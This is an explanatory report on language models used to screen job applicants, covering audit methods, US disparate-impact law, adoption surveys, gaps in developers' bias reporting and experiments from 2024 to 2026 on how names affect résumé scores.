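# Language models in hiring: why deployment runs ahead of bias audits

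## How language models judge job applicants and what a bias audit measures

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to read and write language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Employers now use language models to pull facts out of résumés, score applicants, write summaries for recruiters and sometimes conduct a first interview. A screener is a tool that scores, ranks, summarises or rejects applications before a human reads them, or instead of a human. A bias audit tests whether a screener treats groups of people differently or produces different results for them.

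Most of the methods for testing a language model that screens job applicants already exist. Economists were sending employers fake résumés to test for discrimination long before language models existed, and American courts have heard disputes over unfair hiring tests since the 1970s. But employers can use a model to screen real applicants for months before anyone outside the companies involved tests it, and by then a newer model may have replaced it.

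Several organisations usually share responsibility for a screener. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the language model. The vendor builds a hiring product on that model. The employer buys the product and uses it on applicants.

### From résumé to shortlist

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a claims analyst at an insurance company. She uploads a PDF to the careers page, and it goes into an applicant tracking system, which is software that employers use to collect applications, build a profile of each candidate and move people from one stage to the next. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies have one, according to an industry report cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

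Software first has to turn the applicant's PDF into text and sort the text into fields for employers, dates, degrees and skills. Older parsers do this with fixed rules, and a language model can do it too. Mistakes at this step carry into later ones. If the parser misreads a two-column layout and loses the end date of her last job, her file may show a three-year gap that she never had.

The system then compares her profile with the job description. The simplest method counts shared keywords. Embedding search is more flexible: a language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of closeness between a résumé *r* and a job description *j* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

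cos(r, j) = (r · j) / (‖r‖ × ‖j‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as the texts become less similar in meaning. "Processed insurance claims" can score high against "experience in claims handling" even though the phrases share only one word. The output is a single number per applicant, without reasons. Anything in the text can raise or lower that number slightly, including the applicant's name if the vendor left it in.

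A vendor can also give a model the résumé along with a prompt, written instructions that contain the job requirements and the employer's screening rules. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe a reference design for such a screener. They call the form of answer that the prompt requests the decision interface, and they tested six: a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a checklist that takes each qualification separately, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of a whole list. The interface affects which applicants get through. In tests of four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles, numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two candidates, the order of the résumés changed which one it picked.

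Suppose the model gives the claims analyst 68 out of 100. The effect of that score depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, she gets a rejection email without anyone having read her file. If the recruiter instead opens only the top 50 of 900 applications, the cut-off is that week's fiftieth-highest score, which nobody chose in advance.

If an applicant scores above the cutoff, the recruiter sees them in a ranked list, perhaps with a score and a short summary. The summary can leave out a certificate that would have got them the job. Roy and colleagues point out that even if the recruiter formally makes the decision, the screening system may already have influenced which applications get attention and how candidates come across. Some products also use a model in the interview, to ask questions in a chat or call or to score the transcript afterwards.

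A typical division of control looks like this, though contracts and products differ:

| Step | What a language model may do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Sort the résumé into fields | Vendor |
| Matching | Produce the embeddings | Developer supplies the model; vendor decides what text goes in |
| Scoring | Return a score, verdict or ranking | Developer supplies the model; vendor writes the prompt; employer supplies requirements and rules |
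| Cut-off | Usually nothing | Employer, often starting from the vendor's default |
| Recruiter's view | Write summaries | Vendor designs the screen; employer decides how much recruiters must read |
| Interview | Ask questions or score answers | Vendor builds the tool; employer chooses the questions and how much the result counts |

The developer usually doesn't know which applicants were rejected, and the employer may not know which model the product uses or that the vendor has recently replaced it. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules, interface and permissions, rather than of the language model alone. Under their permissions, a recruiter may ask for an assessment, but only a designated administrator may waive a job requirement. If they are right about configuration, a good test result for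 the model alone is weak evidence about the product the employer bought.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of hiring discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. If a screener marks a résumé down because the applicant's name sounds Black, that is disparate treatment. If it marks down every employment gap longer than a year, it applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule has a disparate impact on women because they more often take time out to care for children.

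Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company had required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the test. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the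 employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The word "particular" makes it harder for an applicant rejected by a screener to bring a claim. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that raw workforce statistics were not enough and required the workers to isolate the practice that caused the disparity. For software, that means obtaining the screener's pass rates by group, which only the vendor and the employer are likely to have. The last step could be easier with a language model than with a paper exam, since an expert can run the same applications through a different prompt and count who passes.

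### Two kinds of audit

A paired-résumé audit is an experiment in which the auditor gives a screener two résumés that differ only in a cue, such as the name, and compares the decisions. The main result is the callback gap, the difference in percentage points between the rates at which two groups advance. Since nothing else differs within a pair, a consistent gap means that the cue is affecting the decision, which is disparate treatment.

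An outcome audit uses real applicants. The auditor counts how many people from each group applied and how many the tool advanced, then compares the share advanced from each group. The comparison captures the combined effect of the résumés and the tool, which makes it the natural evidence of disparate impact, but the auditor can't tell from it why the shares differ.

Paired-résumé audits and outcome audits can disagree in either direction. The screener that penalises employment gaps shows a callback gap of zero when the names on a thousand résumés are swapped, but it advances women less often in the real applicant pool. The reverse can happen when the women who apply for a job are better qualified than the men, so that a fair reader would advance 36% of the women and 30% of the men. A screener that penalises female names just enough to advance only 30% of the women would pass an outcome audit,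 but a paired-résumé audit would detect the penalty.

Outcome audits usually report an impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances, and the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to the insurance company, and the screener advances 180 of the men and 84 of the women:

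- Men: 180 / 600 = 0.30, so their impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1
- Women: 84 / 400 = 0.21, so their impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The screener's ratio was 0.70. It would have needed to advance 12 more women, 96 in total, to reach 0.8.

The rule dates from 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the regulations of the EEOC (2024), federal agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. However, a larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

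Both exceptions matter in practice. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool advances three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but advancing one more woman would bring it to 1. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the rates are 30% and 27%, the ratio is 0.90, well above the rule's threshold. Yet chance would almost never produce a difference that large in a pool of that size, and 300 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The legal test for discrimination is instead the three-step procedure in the statute.

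Many screening tools return a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so they have no selection rate to measure. For these tools, New York City's audit requirement uses the share of each group that scores above the median. But the ratio between two groups' shares depends on the cut-off. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, about 54% of one and 46% of the other score above the median, for a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the rates are about 11.7% and 8.3%, and the ratio drops to 0.70, so scores that pass at the median fail at this cut-off.

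An auditor also has to decide how much of the hiring process to count. Under the guidelines, if the whole process for a job shows no adverse impact, agencies will usually not expect the employer to examine each component. A screener with a ratio of 0.70 could therefore go unexamined because recruiters' later decisions offset the disparity. But Gerchick and colleagues argue that an audit of one tool alone is incomplete, because hiring often involves several connected tools and human decisions, and some people are hired through informal channels. An auditor therefore needs figures for both the screener and the final result.

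The guidelines may not last much longer, because on June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argue that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability have a reason to monitor and adjust the racial make-up of their hires, which is itself racial discrimination. Their example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better on a promotion exam and the city risked a discrimination claim whether it kept the results or threw them out. The lawyers treat disparate impact as only a way to expose likely intentional discrimination, and say an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department told businesses that using aptitude tests, criminal-background checks or SAT scores does not violate Title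 VII merely because results differ between groups.

This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse a practice that works as a barrier, because Congress was concerned with consequences as well as motives. The executive branch also cannot repeal a statute by issuing an opinion. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that Title VII has not changed and private plaintiffs can still sue. The DOJ opinion does not address age discrimination, and it accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, so selection rates would still have some legal use even if its view prevailed.

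The EEOC plans to withdraw its interpretive guidelines, including its version of the four-fifths rule and its instructions for proving that a test is job-related. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The White House was reviewing the proposal in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the guidelines are withdrawn, employers would still face private suits and state regulators.

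### The human baseline

A language model that screens résumés should be compared with the people who would otherwise read them, and those people are not neutral either. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés that were randomly assigned African American or white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with African American names about 15. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than those with African American names.

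In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average rate for Black names.

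That result shows that the four-fifths rule is a poor test of disparate treatment. The figures imply contact rates of roughly 23% for Black names and 25% for white ones, an impact ratio of about 0.92. If the 108 companies were a single employer, it would easily pass, whereas the 2004 result, at about 0.67, would fail. But Kline and colleagues say an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision to contact someone depends on perceived race, whatever the size of the gap. They identified 23 of the companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%.

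The averages also hid large differences between companies. The fifth of companies with the worst racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools many employers can therefore find no gender gap even when applicants face a large one at individual companies. These differences also suggest that a widely used model could be worse than many separate biased recruiters, even if its average gap is smaller, because a candidate it marks down may face the same penalty at every employer that uses it.

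Software probably explains little of the human baseline. Kline and colleagues found that callback gaps varied little across the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites, and took this as a sign that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. Gaps were much smaller at firms with more centralised contact, where callbacks came from the same phone numbers. That counts in favour of standardised screening, though a language model may not have the same effect as a central human resources office.

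### Audit delay

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model far more easily. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. The researchers told each of fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. They did not have to set up voicemail boxes or wait 30 days. However, they could test only bare models with their own prompt, not a vendor's finished product.

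Audit delay is the time between a tool or model version coming into use and its first public test. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the fourteen, was released in March 2026 and the paper appeared in June, so the delay for that version was at most about three months. The start date is often hard to establish for hiring products because vendors don't have to announce which version they use or when they switch.

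A traditional aptitude test is much easier to audit because its questions and scoring key stay the same, so evidence accumulates. The EEOC guidelines rely on this stability. When an employer has too few applicants for reliable results, agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at results from elsewhere if the procedure was the same and the circumstances were similar. Once a study has shown that a test is valid, the employer may keep using it until it is reasonably due for review. None of this works well if the language model screening applicants is replaced after six months.

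Suppose the true selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. An outcome audit needs about 850 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. An employer with 200 applicants a month, half of them women, needs eight and a half months to collect that many. If the vendor changes models every six months, the employer never has enough data on any one version, and pooling data from two versions gives an average that may describe neither.

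Gao and colleagues found that the callback gap differed between OpenAI's models. It was 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, and 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024. In GPT-5.4-mini they found no gap distinguishable from zero. Because these are separate models released more than a year apart, the results are weak evidence of how much a minor update changes the gap. But they show that a finding about one model cannot be assumed to hold for its successor without a new test.

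Hiring is a tiny part of what general-purpose models do, so an update made for another purpose can make a bias audit out of date. A developer may retrain a model to write better code or refuse fewer harmless requests, and may change how it judges job applicants without noticing. The vendor may also miss the change if its software requests the model by a general name that the developer assigns to the newest version. Where the developer offers dated versions, the vendor can use one to keep the screener unchanged for a while. But developers retire old versions, and then the audit has to be repeated.

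## How fast adoption has been and what developers report at release

In December 2025, SHRM, a professional association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals from its research panel about AI use by American employers. *The State of AI in HR 2026* reports that 39% said their department already used AI, and 7% expected it to start during 2026. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. Another 23% worked for organisations that used AI only outside HR, and 31% for organisations with no plans to use it.

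These figures are rougher than they look because SHRM surveyed its own panel and did not weight the answers to match American employers as a whole. SHRM also reports 1,908 respondents in the text but 1,722 in its notes on method, although the difference would only change the margin of error from about 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

Fifty-six percent of respondents said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. Those who did mostly looked at productivity, costs, decision-making and employee satisfaction. None of these measures is a bias audit, so the 56% figure does not show how many employers skip bias audits. But if a plaintiff proves a disparate impact, an employer with no record of whether its screener picks good candidates will struggle to show that the screener is job-related.

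Counting employers also understates how many applicants are involved, because large employers are more likely to use AI. SHRM found that 60% of HR departments used AI at organisations with at least 5,000 employees, compared with 33% at those with fewer than 100. Suppose a region has 90 small employers that get 100 applications a year each, and 10 very large ones that get 5,000 each. At SHRM's rates, 36 of the 100 employers would use AI in HR, and they would receive 33,000 of the 59,000 applications, or 56%. Some employers use AI only to schedule interviews or place job adverts, so the share of applications it screens would be smaller.

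Figures for business in general are much further apart. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the share of organisations using AI in 2025 at 88%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026.

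The McKinsey and Census Bureau figures can both be right, because the surveys cover different mixes of firms. The 88% comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Its next edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found 89%, and more than a third of the respondents in its breakdown by company size worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The Census Bureau samples American firms of every size, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the share using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Neither survey is a good guide to AI use in hiring, since both count a company as a user even if it uses AI only to write adverts for its products.

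### Why other surveys report 73% to 99%

Surveys of people who hire tend to produce far higher figures than SHRM's 27%. The headline figure in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) is 73%. Resume Genius, another résumé company, found 79%, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026). Insight Global's *AI in Hiring 2025* (2025) has the highest figure, 99%. A survey of recruiters described in Recruiting Headlines' *New Research Finds Candidates Are Outpacing Employers in AI Adoption* found 69%.

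| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM, December 2025 | 1,908 HR professionals | AI in recruiting | 27% |
| Recruiting Headlines | More than 400 US recruiting leaders and practitioners | AI "in some capacity" | 69% |
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US HR employees involved in hiring and workforce decisions | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |
| Resume Genius, 2026 | 1,000 hiring managers | AI anywhere in hiring | 79% |
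| Insight Global, October 2024 | 1,005 HR and recruiting executives at organisations with 100 or more employees | AI "in some capacity" in hiring | 99% |

Estimates of adoption differ partly because of how survey questions are worded. In the Recruiting Headlines survey, 69% of companies used AI in some capacity, but only 18% used it broadly across hiring. In the same survey, 58% of recruiting leaders were unclear about the difference between AI and automation, so some may have counted a program that books interviews as AI. Resume Genius (2026) lists writing job descriptions (46%) and scheduling interviews (41%) as uses of AI, along with screening applications (58%).

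The figures also depend on who was asked. SHRM asked HR professionals in general, including people who work on pay or training, while the surveys with higher figures went to people who hire. Insight Global also left out small employers.

Neither the wording of the question nor company size can account for Insight Global's 99% figure. In the same survey, 92% said they used AI specifically to screen résumés or pre-screen interviews, which is much narrower than using it "in some capacity". Among the largest employers SHRM surveyed, more than a year later, only 60% used AI anywhere in HR. Insight Global's three-point margin of error covers only chance, not the possibility that its panel overrepresented AI enthusiasts.

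The sponsors also have something to sell. Insight Global, a staffing company, uses the report to promote its division that sells AI services. Résumé companies benefit when job seekers believe software will read their applications. These interests don't make the numbers false, but the 99% figure is too far from the others to rely on.

Adoption figures may also be too low. The Census researchers found that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot is using a language model to screen applicants, even if the head of HR would truthfully say that the company doesn't have a tool for this.

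The speed of adoption is harder to establish. HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), from a vendor of AI interviews and assessments, reports that 77% of HR leaders use AI weekly or daily, up from 54% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. But HireVue's *2025 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2025) gave 58% and 72% for the same two years. Résumé screening rose to 43%, from 35% in HCAMag's *Use of AI tools in hiring surges among HR leaders globally*. Only 41% of HireVue's 2026 respondents said they trusted AI systems overall, and 46% named biased recommendations as a concern.

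Official figures for AI use by American firms from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable. The reported share rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% around the end of the year, but the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The question had asked about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes HR for the first time. Growth since then has been modest. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed (2026), which was reporting on a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis.

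The claim of very fast adoption is true of individual HR staff trying AI tools. For the share of employers using AI to recruit at the end of 2025, about a quarter is a better estimate than nearly all, and the share using language models must be lower if some of those tools are older matching software. A quarter of employers can still expose a great many applicants to a model before anyone has tested it.

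### What developers publish with a new model

Developers usually release a model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the model and gives its test results. On the day of release, these results are often the only test evidence available to a vendor choosing a model for a hiring screener.

Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks, or standard tests, developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on tests of capabilities such as general knowledge, science and programming. On nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, most of the 63 possible results were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the nine.

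Only one of those nine, BBQ, measures fairness and bias. It consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions leave out the fact needed to answer them, so the correct choice is that the answer is unknown. A model loses marks if it instead picks the person who fits a stereotype. The other eight cover topics such as security, factual accuracy and manipulation, and none of the nine is a test of hiring.

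A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a model will screen résumés fairly. BBQ lets a model answer "unknown," an option hiring decisions rarely offer, and a model that avoids obvious stereotypes on the test could still give slightly lower scores to résumés with certain names. Safety scores are also now too close together to help a vendor much in choosing a model. On HELM Safety, a set of tests that includes BBQ, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

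Developers have also become less open in general, at least by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose about building a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, but Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

An average like this can fall because companies disclose less, or because the index adds secretive companies or harder questions. The mix of companies probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since leaving out the three lowest of the thirteen scores for 2025 raises the average only to about 48, still well below the 2024 level. Harder questions could account for more of it. Whatever the cause, the index covers topics from training data to usage policies, so its average is weak evidence about bias tests in particular.

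### Developers' reports compared with outside tests

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for bias results directly, along with six other subjects such as privacy and environmental costs. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored the reports on each subject from 0 to 3:

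- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as a line saying that the developer checks for bias
- 2: a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with too little about the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

The scores measure detail and not quality, so a full account of a badly designed test can earn a 3.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. A regression found this gap in all seven subjects, with log-odds ratios between −2.22 and −4.66, which means a developer's report had between about a ninth and a hundredth of an outside evaluation's odds of reaching a higher score. The documents released with new models averaged only about 0.56 across all 186 models, when the paper's quarterly averages are weighted by the number of models. The 0.77 figure therefore probably includes results that developers published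 later.

Part of the gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They gave a release report a zero on bias if it had no bias evaluation. But they found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so an outside paper on bias was almost certain to score well on bias. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders explain their tests better than developers do, but it doesn't show that outsiders have tested most models. Outsiders focus on popular models, testing American ones the most and Chinese ones second. If a vendor uses an obscure model to save money, there may be no outside test of it.

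For bias alone, the quarterly figures work out as follows by year:

| Year of release | Developers' reports | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.57 |

All four averages are below 1, the score for a vague mention. Reuel and colleagues also found the decline within individual companies, though a change in which companies release models could explain some of it. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. But the eleven models from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.09, the highest quarterly average since early 2023. This could be the start of a recovery or chance variation in a small sample.

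Google had the highest average score for reporting on bias among the sixteen developers in the paper's main comparison, at 2.0. OpenAI averaged 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. AI21 Labs averaged zero despite scoring 66 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, far above Google's 41, which suggests that a developer can be open about much of its work and publish nothing on bias.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One interviewee from a company said bias was not a priority and, given the political climate, was "something we downplay". Another thought that bias depends too much on context and that no evaluations for it exist. The same person said companies pay more attention to toxic output because they worry about their reputations. The sample is small, but the accounts fit the low scores.

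One interviewee said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Employers aren't pressing developers much over regulation, since 57% of SHRM's respondents in states with laws on AI at work did not know about those laws.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out finished products such as screeners. They argue that these need tests designed for their own setting, and that developers often lack the necessary knowledge. That is reasonable, since OpenAI doesn't know what an insurance company wants in a claims analyst. But the vendor did not train the model and may rely on what the developer says about its general behaviour. The employer may in turn assume that the vendor has tested the whole product, so all three may reasonably leave the hiring test to someone else.

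### How long a version stays current

Outsiders who want to fill the gap have little time between model versions. The version dates in Stanford HAI's charts are April 14, 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, August 7 for GPT-5 and November 13 for GPT-5.1, intervals of 115 and 98 days. GPT-5.2 came next, and GPT-5.4-mini, which Gao and colleagues tested, followed in March 2026. At that rate, three or more new versions could appear during the year that New York City accepts a bias audit.

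Some intervals are much shorter. Stanford HAI's report lists two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20, labelled 0305 and 0309, which are apparently dates in March 2026, four days apart. The report's table of reported benchmarks was out of date on publication for four of its seven models. The table covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, but the report gives results elsewhere for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

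Vendors can stay on an older version for a while, but good independent studies take a long time. Reuel and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2025 and published their paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. A bias study on the same schedule would describe models that many vendors had already replaced.

### Testing without publishing

Developers can fairly reply that an empty cell in a table of published results doesn't mean nobody ran the test. Stanford HAI says the leading companies evaluate their models internally and have people try to provoke harmful behaviour, but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It also accepts that fairness is hard to score in general, because a measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis.

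The second point is a good reason not to rely on a single fairness score, but it doesn't justify declining to publish a hiring test, where the context is known. Gao and colleagues needed no special access for their name experiment, so a developer could run something similar before every release. It is hard to know whether any developer does so privately, though the interviewee's statement that evaluations depend on sales, business metrics or regulation gives some reason for doubt.

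Suppose a developer assures a vendor that its internal tests found no meaningful racial bias in hiring. The vendor can't tell which groups the developer compared, whether the model gave scores or yes-or-no answers, whether the tested version is the one on sale, or how many résumés the test used. The number of résumés could determine whether the assurance is informative. If a model treats the two résumés differently in 10% of matched pairs, a test with 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on the callback gap. That is about twice the 2.1-point gap Kline and colleagues found among large American employers, so the test could easily miss a gap of that size. With 20,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.4 points.

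Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in what developers report by testing the bare model themselves, which they can't do for something like energy use, where they depend on the developer's data. But they can't find out whether the developer ran five tests and reported only the most favourable, or whether it found a problem and fixed it before release. If it did fix one, they don't know what to check in the next version. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer test it, so an applicant who suspects it treated her unfairly has to rely on whatever records the companies kept.

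## Résumé experiments from 2024 to 2026 and the change in the direction of bias

Between March and July 2024, three research groups published large experiments in which language models judged résumés carrying different names. All three found that the name affected the result, but they differed on which groups benefited. One found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and penalised Black men. Another found that eight models slightly favoured women and racial minorities, and the third found that white names were favoured in 85% of tests. In June 2026 Gao and colleagues proposed an explanation that could reconcile such results, which is that an older model reproduced the bias of human recruiters, while newer ones are neutral or biased in the opposite direction. But their evidence about older models comes from a single model, and the release date they give for it is probably wrong.

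### Three experiments in 2024

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each candidate's work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and added a name that signalled race and gender. Random assignment makes the groups equal on average in a sample this large, even though the résumés were not in matched pairs. GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100.

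Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. An audit that looked only at race would miss most of these differences. If the groups are equal in size, Black candidates average (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 = 0.038 points above white men, and white candidates average (0.223 + 0) / 2 = 0.112. The racial gap is only about 0.07 points because the bonus for Black women offsets the penalty for Black men. Women average 0.45 points higher than men by the same calculation.

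GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so Black men's average loss of 0.303 points out of 100 could mean that about one in sixteen of them dropped a whole step, say from 80 to 75. An and colleagues estimated that with a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black men would advance 1.4 percentage points less often than comparable white men. White women would advance 1.4 points more often than white men, and Black women 1.7 points more often.

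The bonus for women was larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, on résumés from California and New York than on those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. The researchers note that five states are too few to show that politics explains the difference.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black college would have revealed the original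 applicant's gender or race. The model read the job requirements, résumé and interview transcript, wrote a summary, and rated the applicant from 1 to 5.

Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than white applicants, though these differences varied more between models and were smaller in Mistral's. In GPT-3.5, the direction of the differences stayed the same when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, dropped the summary, left out the interview, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia.

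An outcome audit of the original 801 applicants was much less conclusive. When applicants needed a score of 5 to pass, GPT-3.5 advanced Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. All of these estimates were imprecise. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the groups' relative pass rates, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

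Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models of the kind that match résumés to job descriptions. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, from teachers to chief executives, and put different first names at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams. For each job description, they kept the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it. They used a chi-square test to check whether the selected résumés were split between groups more unevenly than expected by chance.

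Wilson and Caliskan tested three models on nine occupations, which gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared Black men's names with white men's, the white men's names did better in all 27 tests.

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant lead, not the size of that lead. The experiment involved more than three million comparisons, enough for a small imbalance to be significant. The 8.6% figure must be an average over some larger set of tests or a mistake, since 8.6% of 27 tests is 2.3 tests.

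A bigger problem is that the direction of the bias depended on which names were used. In the main experiment, the white names were chosen to be about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

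Real white applicants tend to have more common names, so the first list is closer to what applicants would experience. But with that list, a penalty for rare names can't be distinguished from a penalty for Black names, so the second list is the better test of whether the models respond to race itself. In legal terms, the main result is evidence of disparate impact and much weaker evidence of disparate treatment.

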